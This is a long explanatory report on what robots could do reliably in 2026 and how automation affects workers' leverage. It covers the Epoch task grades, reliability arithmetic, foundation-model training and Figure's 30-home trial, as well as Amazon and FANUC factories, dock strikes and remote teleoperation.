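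Binder also cites the split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers that a cable opens and closes. It has no sense of touch, yet amputees use it to farm and weld. This is good evidence that much skilled work doesn't require human-like fingers. It is weaker evidence that a simple gripper and a clever program would be enough, because the wearer can feel the pull of the cable, brace things against their body and, often, use a natural hand.

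Brooks says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, where the usual robot hand is still a two-fingered gripper based on a 1960s design. This is a serious problem for robots with human-like hands, but less of one for robots in general, because factories have used those grippers productively for decades. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

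Lee's main objection is about wear. He argues that a robot would not be worth having if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. At the $30 an hour that Binder assumes for human labour, a week of work around the clock is worth about $5,000. Such a robot could pay for itself only if each repair cost much less than that, and its owner would depend on whoever did the repairs.

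Poor hardware also limits how well robots can be trained. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who notes that a robot trained on demonstrations can do no better than the person operating it. That person gets little sense of what the robot is touching and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Better hands would therefore improve the training data and eventually the robot's control.

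The evidence favours Cotra and Binder on what limits a robot during a task of a few minutes, and Lee on what limits it over a year of work. The difference affects how much warning manual workers would get. If control is the main obstacle, a software update could teach a new trade to every suitable robot already in service, and workers in that trade could lose much of their leverage within months. If the main obstacle is wear and repair, workers would have more warning, because robots will replace them only as fast as factories can build durable machines.

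## What can robots do reliably in 2026?

Robots in 2026 work reliably where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit them, as in a warehouse, or where small errors do little harm, as on the open seabed. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from demonstrations, in which the developer chooses the task, the setting and often the footage. A pilot is better evidence because the robot has to work at a real site, though only on a small scale. The best evidence is paid productive work, which customers keep buying because it is worth the money.

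Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed 14 tasks for the research institute Epoch AI in February. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm or a drone. They left out robots that follow a script or rely on a remote operator, which excludes most robots now in factories. They compared success rates, speed, cost and transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in a new place without retraining.

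Each task received one of five grades. "Early research stage" means robots have done only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. "Pilot deployment" means they do real work within a limited area or role. "Production deployment" means they are in commercial use with proven economic value.

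| Task | Grade, February 2026 | Speed compared with a person | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater inspection | Production | No comparison | Works in open water |
| Warehouse picking | Production | Close to human | Thousands of object types, fixed sites |
| Food delivery | Pilot | Up to twice as slow allowed | Small zones in a few cities |
| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Slow, especially at lifts | Largely untested |
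| Package sorting | Validated in lab | 4 times slower | None shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 60% of human speed to 20 times slower | New home, 50 new items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Slow | New homes and items |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Nobody has tried the full task | None shown |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | 3 to 5 times slower | None shown |
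| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | 40% slower at loading a dishwasher | New homes for some subtasks |
| Taking out rubbish | Significant limits | About 10 times slower | None shown |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Up to twice as slow | None shown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | None shown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | No comparison | None shown |

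Only four of the 14 tasks had reached a pilot or production, and of those, only warehouse picking depends on handling objects. Moving around is easier because it requires less precision. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Small wheeled robots have delivered meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, although such robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road. Thousands of self-driving trucks work in remote mines.

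Warehouse picking succeeds because the company controls the building. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, and Amazon's Vulcan arm handles both books and bags of sweets. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, though these are estimates rather than published measurements. An employee still has to bring Stretch to each container, and staff deal with the few items that Vulcan cannot handle.

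Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, which seems a similar job, was still at the demonstration stage in February. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, released an uncut one-hour video in which its robot turned packages and flattened plastic ones so that a scanner could read their barcodes. The company claimed 95% accuracy. It has since claimed that its robots can work eight-hour shifts at human performance levels without help, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI demonstrates Helix-02 humanoid robots on 8-hour shifts*. A paying customer would be more convincing than either demonstration.

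Short demonstrations are especially misleading about precise work. A robot from Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that particular lock. In one experiment a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds over each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoids plug them into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. But nobody has shown a robot cabling the inside of a PC, where space is tight and the robot can see little.

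Furniture assembly was further behind. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley positioned the planks of a simple IKEA shelf while a person drove in all the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the final plank had purpose-built handles.

Folding laundry is the household task that has come closest to paid work, as long as the items are all alike. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. In a separate 24-hour run, it folded over 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%, reportedly at 60% of human speed. It took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that a person would need about a minute. That comparison looks generous to the robot unless the fold was elaborate. Physical Intelligence, working with more varied clothes, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75%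 on harder items such as jeans.

Rivière and Denain don't consider slowness the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the extra hours only partly make up for it. At a quarter of human speed, a robot does five hours of human work in a 20-hour day, so an employer would need 1.6 robots to replace one person on an eight-hour shift. At a tenth of human speed, the employer would need four. Slowness matters less at home, where few people would mind if folding the laundry took all afternoon.

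### Why 95% is not enough

A success rate that sounds high for one step can be far too low for a whole job. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. This assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely. With ten steps:

- at 95% per step, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%
- at 99% per step, it is about 90%
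- at 99.9% per step, it is about 99%

A robot succeeds more often if it notices its mistakes and tries again. With one retry, a step with a 95% success rate succeeds 99.75% of the time (1 − 0.05²), and the ten-step job succeeds about 97.5% of the time. Retrying works for a toy that slips out of a robot's grip, but not for a broken glass or burnt onions. This is one reason cooking is so far behind folding.

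Reliability also determines how many people an automated site still needs. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parcels in an eight-hour shift, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. At 95% reliability there are 50 failures, which take 100 minutes to fix, so one person can look after four robots. At 99.9% there is one failure, and one person could in theory look after 240 robots, though fewer in practice because failures would sometimes coincide and the robots would need other maintenance. Even so, much of the reduction in staff could come from the last few percentage points of improvement, which would be hard to see in a demonstration. Workers might keep most of their leverage while reliability rose from 50% to 95%, then lose it quickly as reliability rose further.

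### How developers train a general robot

In the Epoch assessment, most of the robots that handle objects use a robot foundation model, which developers train on a broad range of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The details vary by company, but training usually combines four methods.

The first is pretraining, which is meant to teach the model patterns that many tasks share, such as how a drawer moves when pulled by its handle. Some developers start with a model that already connects images with language. Others use video, simulations of many kinds of robot, or recordings of real robots.

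People then demonstrate the movements, typically by controlling the robot while a computer records it. They can also demonstrate movements without the robot, which makes it easier to collect data in many places. For *RDT2*, a model designed to control different robot arms, researchers collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device.

Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on demonstrations of one task until the movements it predicts resemble the operator's. This can take thousands of demonstrations. Google DeepMind used 2,000 to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe and 3,000 to teach it a messier version. The robot succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks in a set of difficult household challenges, but its average success rate was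 about 52%.

Robots can also learn through practice, using reinforcement learning. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries variations of a movement, and the training program rewards the ones that work so that the model produces them more often. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the company used this method in simulation, along with over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, to train the part of its system that controls the robot's whole body. The trained controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

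A large model may be too slow to control a robot's every movement directly. Figure's *Helix* therefore uses one part to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a faster part to turn that interpretation into movements 200 times a second.

There is good evidence that broad pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with single-task models in 1,800 real-robot trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task. By early 2026, many of the best robot demonstrations used foundation models, but little of the paid work did. Most of the jobs that robots were already doing commercially, such as warehouse picking and underwater inspection, were simple enough for purpose-built systems.

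### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Foundation models would be most valuable if they let robots routinely transfer skills to new settings. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes doing even a simple task in a new setting as harder than feats of agility, and Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck. In September 2026 Figure tested transfer on a large scale. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training.

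Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a summary in Korean, describes a test in which robots had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. The robots had learned all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. Staff scattered 13 to 15 toys around a room, left four crumpled towels or messed up a bed. The robot received credit only if it finished the whole chore, with time limits of one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure.

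The robots succeeded in 94 of 140 trials with beds (67%), 87 of 140 with towels (62%) and 56 of 140 with toys (40%), or 237 of 420 overall (56%). Figure also tested a model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without pretraining on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model completed 35 of 420 trials (8.3%, which Figure reports as 9%). Since the models differed only in pretraining, the human recordings almost certainly caused the improvement.

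The number of steps helps explain why tidying scored lowest. If each attempt was independent, a 62% chance of folding all four towels implies about 89% per towel, and a 40% chance of picking up all 14 toys implies about 94% per toy. The robots were probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, but tidying required 14 successes in a row rather than four.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in Chinese, reports that two rival roboticists criticised Figure's results. Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. His company reports that its robots folded a garment successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robots had to fold four towels in a row and put them in a basket. At that rate, Sunday's robots would fold four garments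 in a row about 96% of the time, which is still much better than Figure's result, though the tests differ.

Figure's robots made two-thirds of the beds in homes they had never entered, so Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, went too far in concluding that robots trained by imitation do not generalise at all. Zhao's objection is stronger, since few people would leave a robot alone with their children and glassware if it failed at nearly half its chores. Figure ran the trial itself, and the Chinese reporter thought the 30 homes still looked like well-lit show flats. The robots were also slow. In one of Figure's videos, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

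Figure expects more data to raise the success rate. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting a robot's next movement fell with each doubling. The error with the largest amount was also close to the value extrapolated from the other three. But a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee a proportionate increase in finished chores, and the home tests compared only models with and without the pretraining.

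The trial weakens the argument that robots must wait for an enormous stock of robot recordings. Data from people instead of robots raised success from 8% to 56%, and it amounted to far less than the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate of the data gap. The new model also needed only half as much data on a particular chore as its predecessor did for a comparable one. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index, together adding about 35 minutes of experience every second, or 2,100 years of data each year. At that rate, Figure would need almost 48 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

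### What buyers use humanoids for

Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast, but most buyers do not use them to replace manual workers. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimated 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Both firms rank the same five manufacturers in the same order, led by the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree.

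By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of the humanoids were used for entertainment and performance, or for research and producing data to train other robots. Another 19% served or guided customers, 13% worked in manufacturing, and 5% worked in warehouses and logistics. The manufacturing, warehouse and logistics robots numbered about 4,000, and some of them were in pilots.

TechNode (2026), which gives the lower total, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The two breakdowns may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for performances, a common use in China, but they contradict each other if the word means productive labour. Counterpoint's figures are more useful here because they separate factory use from performances.

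Even a successful pilot may depend on a setting that suits the robot. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure robot spent ten months in 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour, over an average of about 29 hours a week. The robot worked on cars that BMW sold, but it did one repetitive job, and BMW mentions extra safety barriers and partitions in its account of the pilot.

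Orders from households show demand for robots that do housework, but they are even weaker evidence that robots can do it alone. The company 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, but promises only basic autonomy at first. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores.

Conventional industrial robots are far more common than humanoids. Salvador cites figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, showing that five million were in operation in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, and if the share going to factories and warehouses stays the same, they will receive about 9,000. Machines may already be able to keep part of a warehouse running when its pickers strike, but they are much less likely to be able to do the same when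 cooks, cleaners or furniture fitters strike.

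## How far can factories and warehouses go without human-like hands?

Most industrial robots have nothing like a human hand. They are useful because engineers change the work before installing them. Someone assembling a pump at a bench looks for each part, turns it the right way round and feels whether it is fully in place. A production engineer tries to make all of that unnecessary. A tray holds every part in the same place at the same angle, so the arm can repeat one movement without searching. Suppliers keep parts nearly identical so that each one fits like the last. Designers replace screws with clips, slope the edges of parts so that they slide into place, and lay out the product so that an arm can add everything from above. Carts and conveyors bring the goods to the fixed arm.

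Even after these changes, someone may still have to fill the tray, and someone has to act when a part jams. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, Lee says that for most tasks a simple robot can already do 90% of the work, as long as a person sets the box of parts next to it. People therefore tend to remain where goods arrive in disorder and where machines break down.

### Plants that run in the dark

A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of one, that runs for long periods with nobody on the floor. The most famous examples belong to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots help make other robots. Manufacturing Dive repeats an often-quoted description of a FANUC factory that makes 50 robots a day and runs for a month with little human input. Jonathan Tilley of the consulting firm McKinsey describes a FANUC plant in Oshino with four workers per shift. The International Federation of Robotics put FANUC's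 total output much higher, at about 8,000 robots a month, or roughly 270 a day, around the time FANUC built its 750,000th.

FANUC describes its plants as less automated than their reputation suggests. *Introduction of Factories* says the machining plants, where machine tools cut metal parts, run unattended for long periods, including nights and weekends. In the plants that build moulding machines and wire-cutting machines, workers still assemble heavy parts together with robots.

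FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* explains how metal cutting can go on for so long without people. The plant has 13 robot cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. The robots lift raw parts from a jumbled pile with a magnet or a suction cup, and can change their fingers to suit the parts' shape. When a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of stopping, which matters because a trivial stoppage at 2 a.m. could last until morning. A large robot holds and turns each part while a small one removes the burrs from its edges, so nobody has to clamp the part to a fixture. FANUC still lists visual inspection and checking screws as difficult to automate.

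People could stop such a plant by staying away, but not quickly. A one-day strike would barely reduce output in cells that can run unattended all weekend. A longer one would reduce it more, because cutting tools go blunt, machines need cleaning, and some faults don't clear on a second try. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a visit to a FANUC site with more than 2,700 robots in 20 factories, where the only worker in sight seemed to be cleaning or lubricating the machines.

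The Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone plant in Beijing in 2024. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) reports that it cost 2.4 billion yuan ($343 million), has 11 production lines and could make more than 10 million phones a year. The six seconds in the title don't match that capacity. One phone every six seconds would be about 5.3 million a year for the whole plant, or 58 million if each line worked at that speed. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation across the whole line at 81% and calls an earlier claim of one phone per second an exaggeration.

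The people who remain at Xiaomi's plant load components into the machines that fill circuit boards, move finished phones to the packaging equipment, supervise, and do repairs. If the loaders stopped working, the machines would run out of components and production would probably stop within hours, but a newcomer could learn their job in days. Repairers would be harder to replace, because few people outside Xiaomi would know how to fix the plant's hardware, 96.8% of which the company developed and made itself.

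### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Most of the robots are low vehicles that drive under a shelving unit, lift it and carry it to a person, who picks the item. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that only a few thousand are arms that handle goods or parcels, though Amazon expects to more than double that number in 2026.

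Vulcan, an arm with force sensors that can both store items and pick them out, comes closest to replacing the person at the shelves. The shelves suit people better than robots because elastic bands hold the goods in and each compartment contains a jumble. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's engineers split up the job of putting an item away. A person typically uses one hand to move the band and shuffle the stored items along, and the other to push the new item in. The robotic system uses a separate hook to pull the bands open, a thin aluminium plank to push the stored items aside, and two paddles fitted with small conveyor belts to feed the new item into the space. Another machine has already turned the item to the right angle, so the gripper never has to adjust its hold.

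In March 2025 these robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Of 100,000 attempts, 86% succeeded, 9% ended with the item still safely in the gripper, and 5% went wrong, mostly because something fell on the floor. One person inspects incoming items and feeds three robots. Together they stow 672 items an hour, which would take 2.8 people by hand, so the system saves a little under two-thirds of the labour. This estimate excludes the work of repairing the robots and picking up what they drop. At those rates, the three robots would drop something about 30 times an hour.

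Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year. A robot working 20 hours every day would stow about 1.6 million items a year, so Amazon would need almost 7,000 robots to stow the 80% of items that the engineers had in mind.

Vulcan's early results at picking were weaker. Huxiu reports that from January to March 2025 it passed about 19% of requests to people because it could not plan a way to get the item out, and succeeded in 91% of the 5,157 extractions it attempted. If both figures cover the same requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of them, well below the 99% or more in the estimates that Rivière and Denain collected. Each failure can also send a whole set of shelves on an extra trip to a human picker. Barchart quotes Aaron Parness, who led Vulcan's development, as saying of having it do every pick and stow, "You would wait your entire life." Amazon has used Vulcan mainly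 for the highest and lowest shelves, which saves workers from climbing ladders and stooping.

The effect on staffing is clearest at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, the company's most advanced when it opened in 2024. A thousand robots allowed the site to employ a quarter fewer workers than it would otherwise have needed, according to internal documents cited in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a New York Times report reposted by apicciano. Outlook Business reports that executives wanted similar designs at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, although Amazon replied that the documents reflected the views of a single team. Needing a quarter fewer workers is a large saving for a company of Amazon's size, but the building was planned around robots and still needed three-quarters of the workers.

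Company-wide figures are harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that the average Amazon warehouse has fewer employees than at any time in 16 years, partly because the company has opened many small delivery sites. Amazon has also stopped using some of its machines, including Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. It presented Blue Jay in October 2025 (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*) and had stopped using it by the following February.

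The remaining workers could bring a warehouse to a halt within minutes. Each stowing robot holds up to 32 items in reserve, so it would run out in less than nine minutes if the person feeding it walked away. Large sites also have many of these workers. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots* describes a Delaware warehouse where about 4,500 people work at any given time, alongside some 6,000 robots.

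Stopping Amazon as a whole is harder than stopping one warehouse, because other warehouses can fill the same orders. In the week before Christmas 2024, members of the Teamsters union, many of them delivery drivers, went on strike at several Amazon sites. The company said its operations were unaffected.

### Tesla's mistake

Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, on an unusually automated line in Fremont, California. It built about 2,400 in the entire last quarter of that year. The following April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated." By then Tesla had removed a complicated network of conveyors meant to carry parts to the line.

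One robot at Tesla was meant to lay a fibreglass mat on top of each battery pack. It often failed to pick the mat up because, as Musk told investors, machines are bad at handling fluff. Engineers eventually asked what the mat was for. It was supposed to reduce noise, but tests with and without it showed no difference, so Tesla removed both the mat and the robot. In June 2018 the company put up a simpler assembly line in a large tent outside, with much less automation. Tesla finally reached its production target in the last week of that month, when it built 5,031 Model 3s, about a fifth of them in the tent.

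People often cite this episode as proof that factories need human hands, and the robots did fail to handle soft parts, for which hiring people was the quickest remedy. But the story of the mat suggests that the problem was partly that Tesla automated tasks before finding out whether they were necessary. Tesla has since automated more where parts are more uniform. Manufacturing Dive cites a report that its Nevada plant, which makes batteries and motors, is 90% automated.

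Tesla's Fremont factory had about 10,000 workers at the time. A car has to pass every station in order, so a few dozen absent people could have stopped the line. The stoppage would have been short, because Tesla was hiring about 400 workers a week and could have put some of them in the empty places. FANUC's four workers per shift may be in a stronger position than a much larger number of assemblers if the FANUC jobs take years to learn, because the company could not replace them quickly.

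### How much handwork is left in mass production?

Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturing has few dexterity bottlenecks left. On this view, specialised machines already do the repetitive physical tasks and people do the thinking, so more dexterous robots would be useful but not transformative. The lights-out plants fit this view, as does a Philips factory in the Netherlands where, according to Tilley, robots outnumber the nine production workers by more than 14 to 1. But that factory makes electric razors, which, like phones, are small, rigid and sold in very large numbers.

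Soft and flexible materials are harder for robots to handle. People still sew most of the world's clothes. In car plants, robots do nearly all the welding, while people fit most of the wiring, carpets and trim. Haraguchi, Domae and colleagues (2011), in *Development of Production Robot System that can Assemble Products*, called cables with connectors an obstacle to automation. CATL did not claim until the mid-2020s that humanoids could plug them in at human speed on a real production line. The view that factories can go far without human-like hands is therefore about right for the share of operations, but it is misleading about the number of people still needed, because workers in a highly automated industry are concentrated in the few operations that machines do badly.

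Rivière and Denain reply that smaller firms cannot justify a custom-built line. Xiaomi's plant shows how much the cost per phone depends on volume. Spread over five years at full capacity, its construction cost comes to about $7 a phone. A firm that made only 100,000 phones a year in the same building would have to recover almost $700 on each. A robot that could learn a new job in an afternoon would change this calculation, because the firm could use it for both brackets and hinges on the same day.

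Small firms can already run some machines unattended. Daryl Edwards, a former plant manager who advises manufacturers on AI, told Manufacturing Dive about a client whose staff set up the cutting machines in the last hour or two of a shift and leave them to run overnight. The firm doesn't need a night shift for this, but it still depends on people to load the machines, and it would lose the overnight production on the first evening of a strike.

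Construction is harder to rearrange around robots, because a building site can't be moved to a stationary arm. Most construction robots do a single task, such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. Builders can move some of the work into factories, for example by ordering complete bathrooms, but somebody still has to connect the pipes on site, in a space that differs from one building to the next.

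Maintenance poses a similar problem, since each fault may be new and the broken part is often behind something else. Designers could build machines from modules that a simple robot can swap, so that faulty ones can be sent to a central workshop. That would help with new equipment but do little for existing pipes, lifts and power lines, many of which will be in use for decades.

### The work on either side of the factory

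A phone factory that needed no workers would still rely on people elsewhere. Its metals come from mines, its chips come from some of the most complicated factories in the world, and trucks and ships carry its products away. Lee argues to Cotra that even if robots did 99% of the work at each of these places, people would have to be on site for the remaining 1%. If the world needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, for example, someone has to be at that mine. His other examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Cotra thinks a mostly automated economy large enough to sustain millions of robots could plausibly need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, possibly tens of millions.

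These people's leverage depends as much on how they are distributed as on how many there are. Workers at a thousand scattered mines would find it hard to strike together, and a buyer could often turn to another mine. Chip factories are few, and their staff know things that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that this knowledge is so valuable that companies will train AI on it, or that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out by trial and error. If she is right, these specialists have the most leverage now, but their employers also have the strongest motive to do without them.

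Ports are scarce, and they have a task that still needs human hands. Containers are held in place on a ship by metal rods and locks, many of which workers called lashers fit and remove by hand, often in cramped spaces on deck. Driverless vehicles have carried containers around terminals in Rotterdam since 1993, so the port needs far fewer people than it once did, but it still needs lashers.

### When the remaining workers refuse

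In October 2025 several hundred lashers, the workers who secure and release containers on ships, went on strike over pay in Rotterdam. For several days the port's container terminals could hardly load or unload ships. Rotterdam normally handles the equivalent of about 38,000 standard containers a day, but its cranes and driverless vehicles were of little use while the containers stayed locked to the decks.

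Each worker has more bargaining power when fewer are needed to close a port. Suppose a closed port loses $10 million a day. If it takes 10,000 workers to close it, each accounts for $1,000 of the loss. If it takes 500, each accounts for $20,000, and the employer can afford to offer each of them far more to come back. Dockworkers in the United States, where ports are less automated, have used the same kind of power to slow automation. About 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and the contract they ratified the following February kept a ban on fully automated equipment.

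A small workforce is also easier to do without if its employer has prepared. Oil refineries were among the first large plants that a few people could run from a control room. In May 2021 ExxonMobil locked out about 650 workers at its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, in a contract dispute. Managers and temporary staff kept the plant running throughout the ten-month lockout. Lashers are harder to replace at short notice, more because ports have few spare people with the right training and safety permits than because the work is hard to learn.

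Governments can also intervene, and they have the most reason to when a stoppage is effective. In 2002 a dispute partly about cargo-tracking technology led employers on the US West Coast to lock out about 10,500 dockworkers, which closed 29 ports. The closure was too costly for the government to leave the dispute to the two sides, and after ten days President George W. Bush obtained a court order that reopened the ports.

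Port workers have mostly used their power to protect pay and jobs, but they have sometimes used it to put pressure on a government. On 1 May 2008 the same union stopped work at all 29 West Coast ports for the day shift to protest against the war in Iraq, although an arbitrator had told its members to report for work. Cargo was moving again that evening, and the war continued. The eight-hour stoppage did the government very little harm, and a longer one would probably have brought another court order.

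## Can remote operators replace workers on site before robots are autonomous?

The workers who remain in an automated port or warehouse are hard to replace partly because their replacements would have to work on site. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, removes that requirement. It could also let robots do physical work years before they can do it alone, because the operator supplies the judgement that the software lacks.

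Teleoperation takes three main forms. Under full control, a person directs the robot's every movement, usually with a headset and hand controllers, so each working robot needs its own operator. Under correction, the robot works alone until it gets stuck, and an operator takes over for a minute or so. Under supervision, the machines always control themselves, and one person oversees many of them and answers their requests for advice, for example about whether a road is closed.

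Some machines combine remote control and autonomy. In certain underground mines, an operator on the surface fills a loader's bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives itself to the tipping point. While it drives, the operator fills another loader's bucket, so one person can run two or three loaders. The operator ratio is the number of machines one remote operator can run or supervise.

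### What distance costs

Delay matters because the operator reacts to an old picture. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay between its driverless taxis and remote staff of 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, half a second passes between an event and the machine's response, even if the operator reacts instantly. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres in that time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a comparison of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 miles an hour.

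Delay also slows work with objects. In the 1960s William Ferrell of MIT found that people controlling a robot arm with a delay made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next, instead of moving the arm continuously. If a job takes ten seconds by hand and needs 20 such movements, a half-second delay adds ten seconds and halves the speed.

Full control also needs a continuous video link. Most networks can carry the video from one robot with three cameras, each sending five megabits per second, but 1,000 of these robots would send 15 gigabits per second. Compressing the video reduces the load but blurs small details, such as the gap between two cans.

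Most operators feel little of what the robot touches, which slows them much as numb fingertips slowed the woman lighting a match in Johansson's experiment. *Uno de los trabajos del futuro en China* (Parolari, 2026) describes operators in Shenzhen who wear gloves that imitate touch. Over a long distance, though, the sensation arrives late, and an operator who reacts to it can make the robot's hand shake.

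If all this reduced robots to a quarter of human speed, replacing 1,000 workers with robots under full control would take 4,000 robots and 4,000 operators. Full control therefore makes sense only where a site is dangerous or hard to reach, or where operators cost far less than workers on site.

### Shops, homes, taxis and cranes

The Tokyo company Telexistence makes robots that restock drinks in the back rooms of convenience stores. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* describes about 60 people in a Manila office building who monitor the robots in more than 300 shops. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a headset and helps recover it. According to Outsource Accelerator, the robots falter about 4% of the time, and each operator handles up to 50 of them. The chip company NVIDIA says the robots restock more than 98% of drinks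 unaided.

The average operator probably handles far fewer than 50 robots. Covering one post around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so a staff of 60 could keep 14 people on duty at a time, or one for every 21 robots. The saving in labour is smaller than that ratio suggests. Robotics & Automation News' *Telexistence to install AI re-stocking robots in 300 convenience stores across Japan* reports that each robot can replace one to three hours of work a day. That makes 300 to 900 hours a day for 300 robots, while 60 operators on 40-hour weeks work about 340. If they spend all of that time on restocking, the robots save no hours at the low estimate, and the benefit comes from paying Manila wages.

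Lawson, one of the chains with restocking robots, has also moved some of its counter work abroad. Unseen Japan reports that people living outside Japan serve customers at Lawson's self-checkouts through on-screen avatars.

There is less evidence about home robots. 1X offers remote help with its NEO robot, but figures on how often owners need it are lacking, and promotional videos are little help. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from humanoid makers and found that only three, all from Figure, included a clear statement that the robot was acting by itself. Honda has a robot that lets people do hands-on work from a distance with help from AI, but the company was still showing it at a trade fair in October 2026, according to Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026).

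Among systems with good figures, driverless taxis have the most vehicles per remote operator. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company provides 400,000 rides a week, so each hour of an agent's time supports about 34 rides. One agent can cover this many vehicles because agents give the cars advice and do not drive them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and several taxi companies described similar arrangements in letters to Senator Markey. Waymo told him that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

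All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their operators step in, so outsiders cannot judge how close the vehicles are to driving without help. Operators' mistakes can also be dangerous. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

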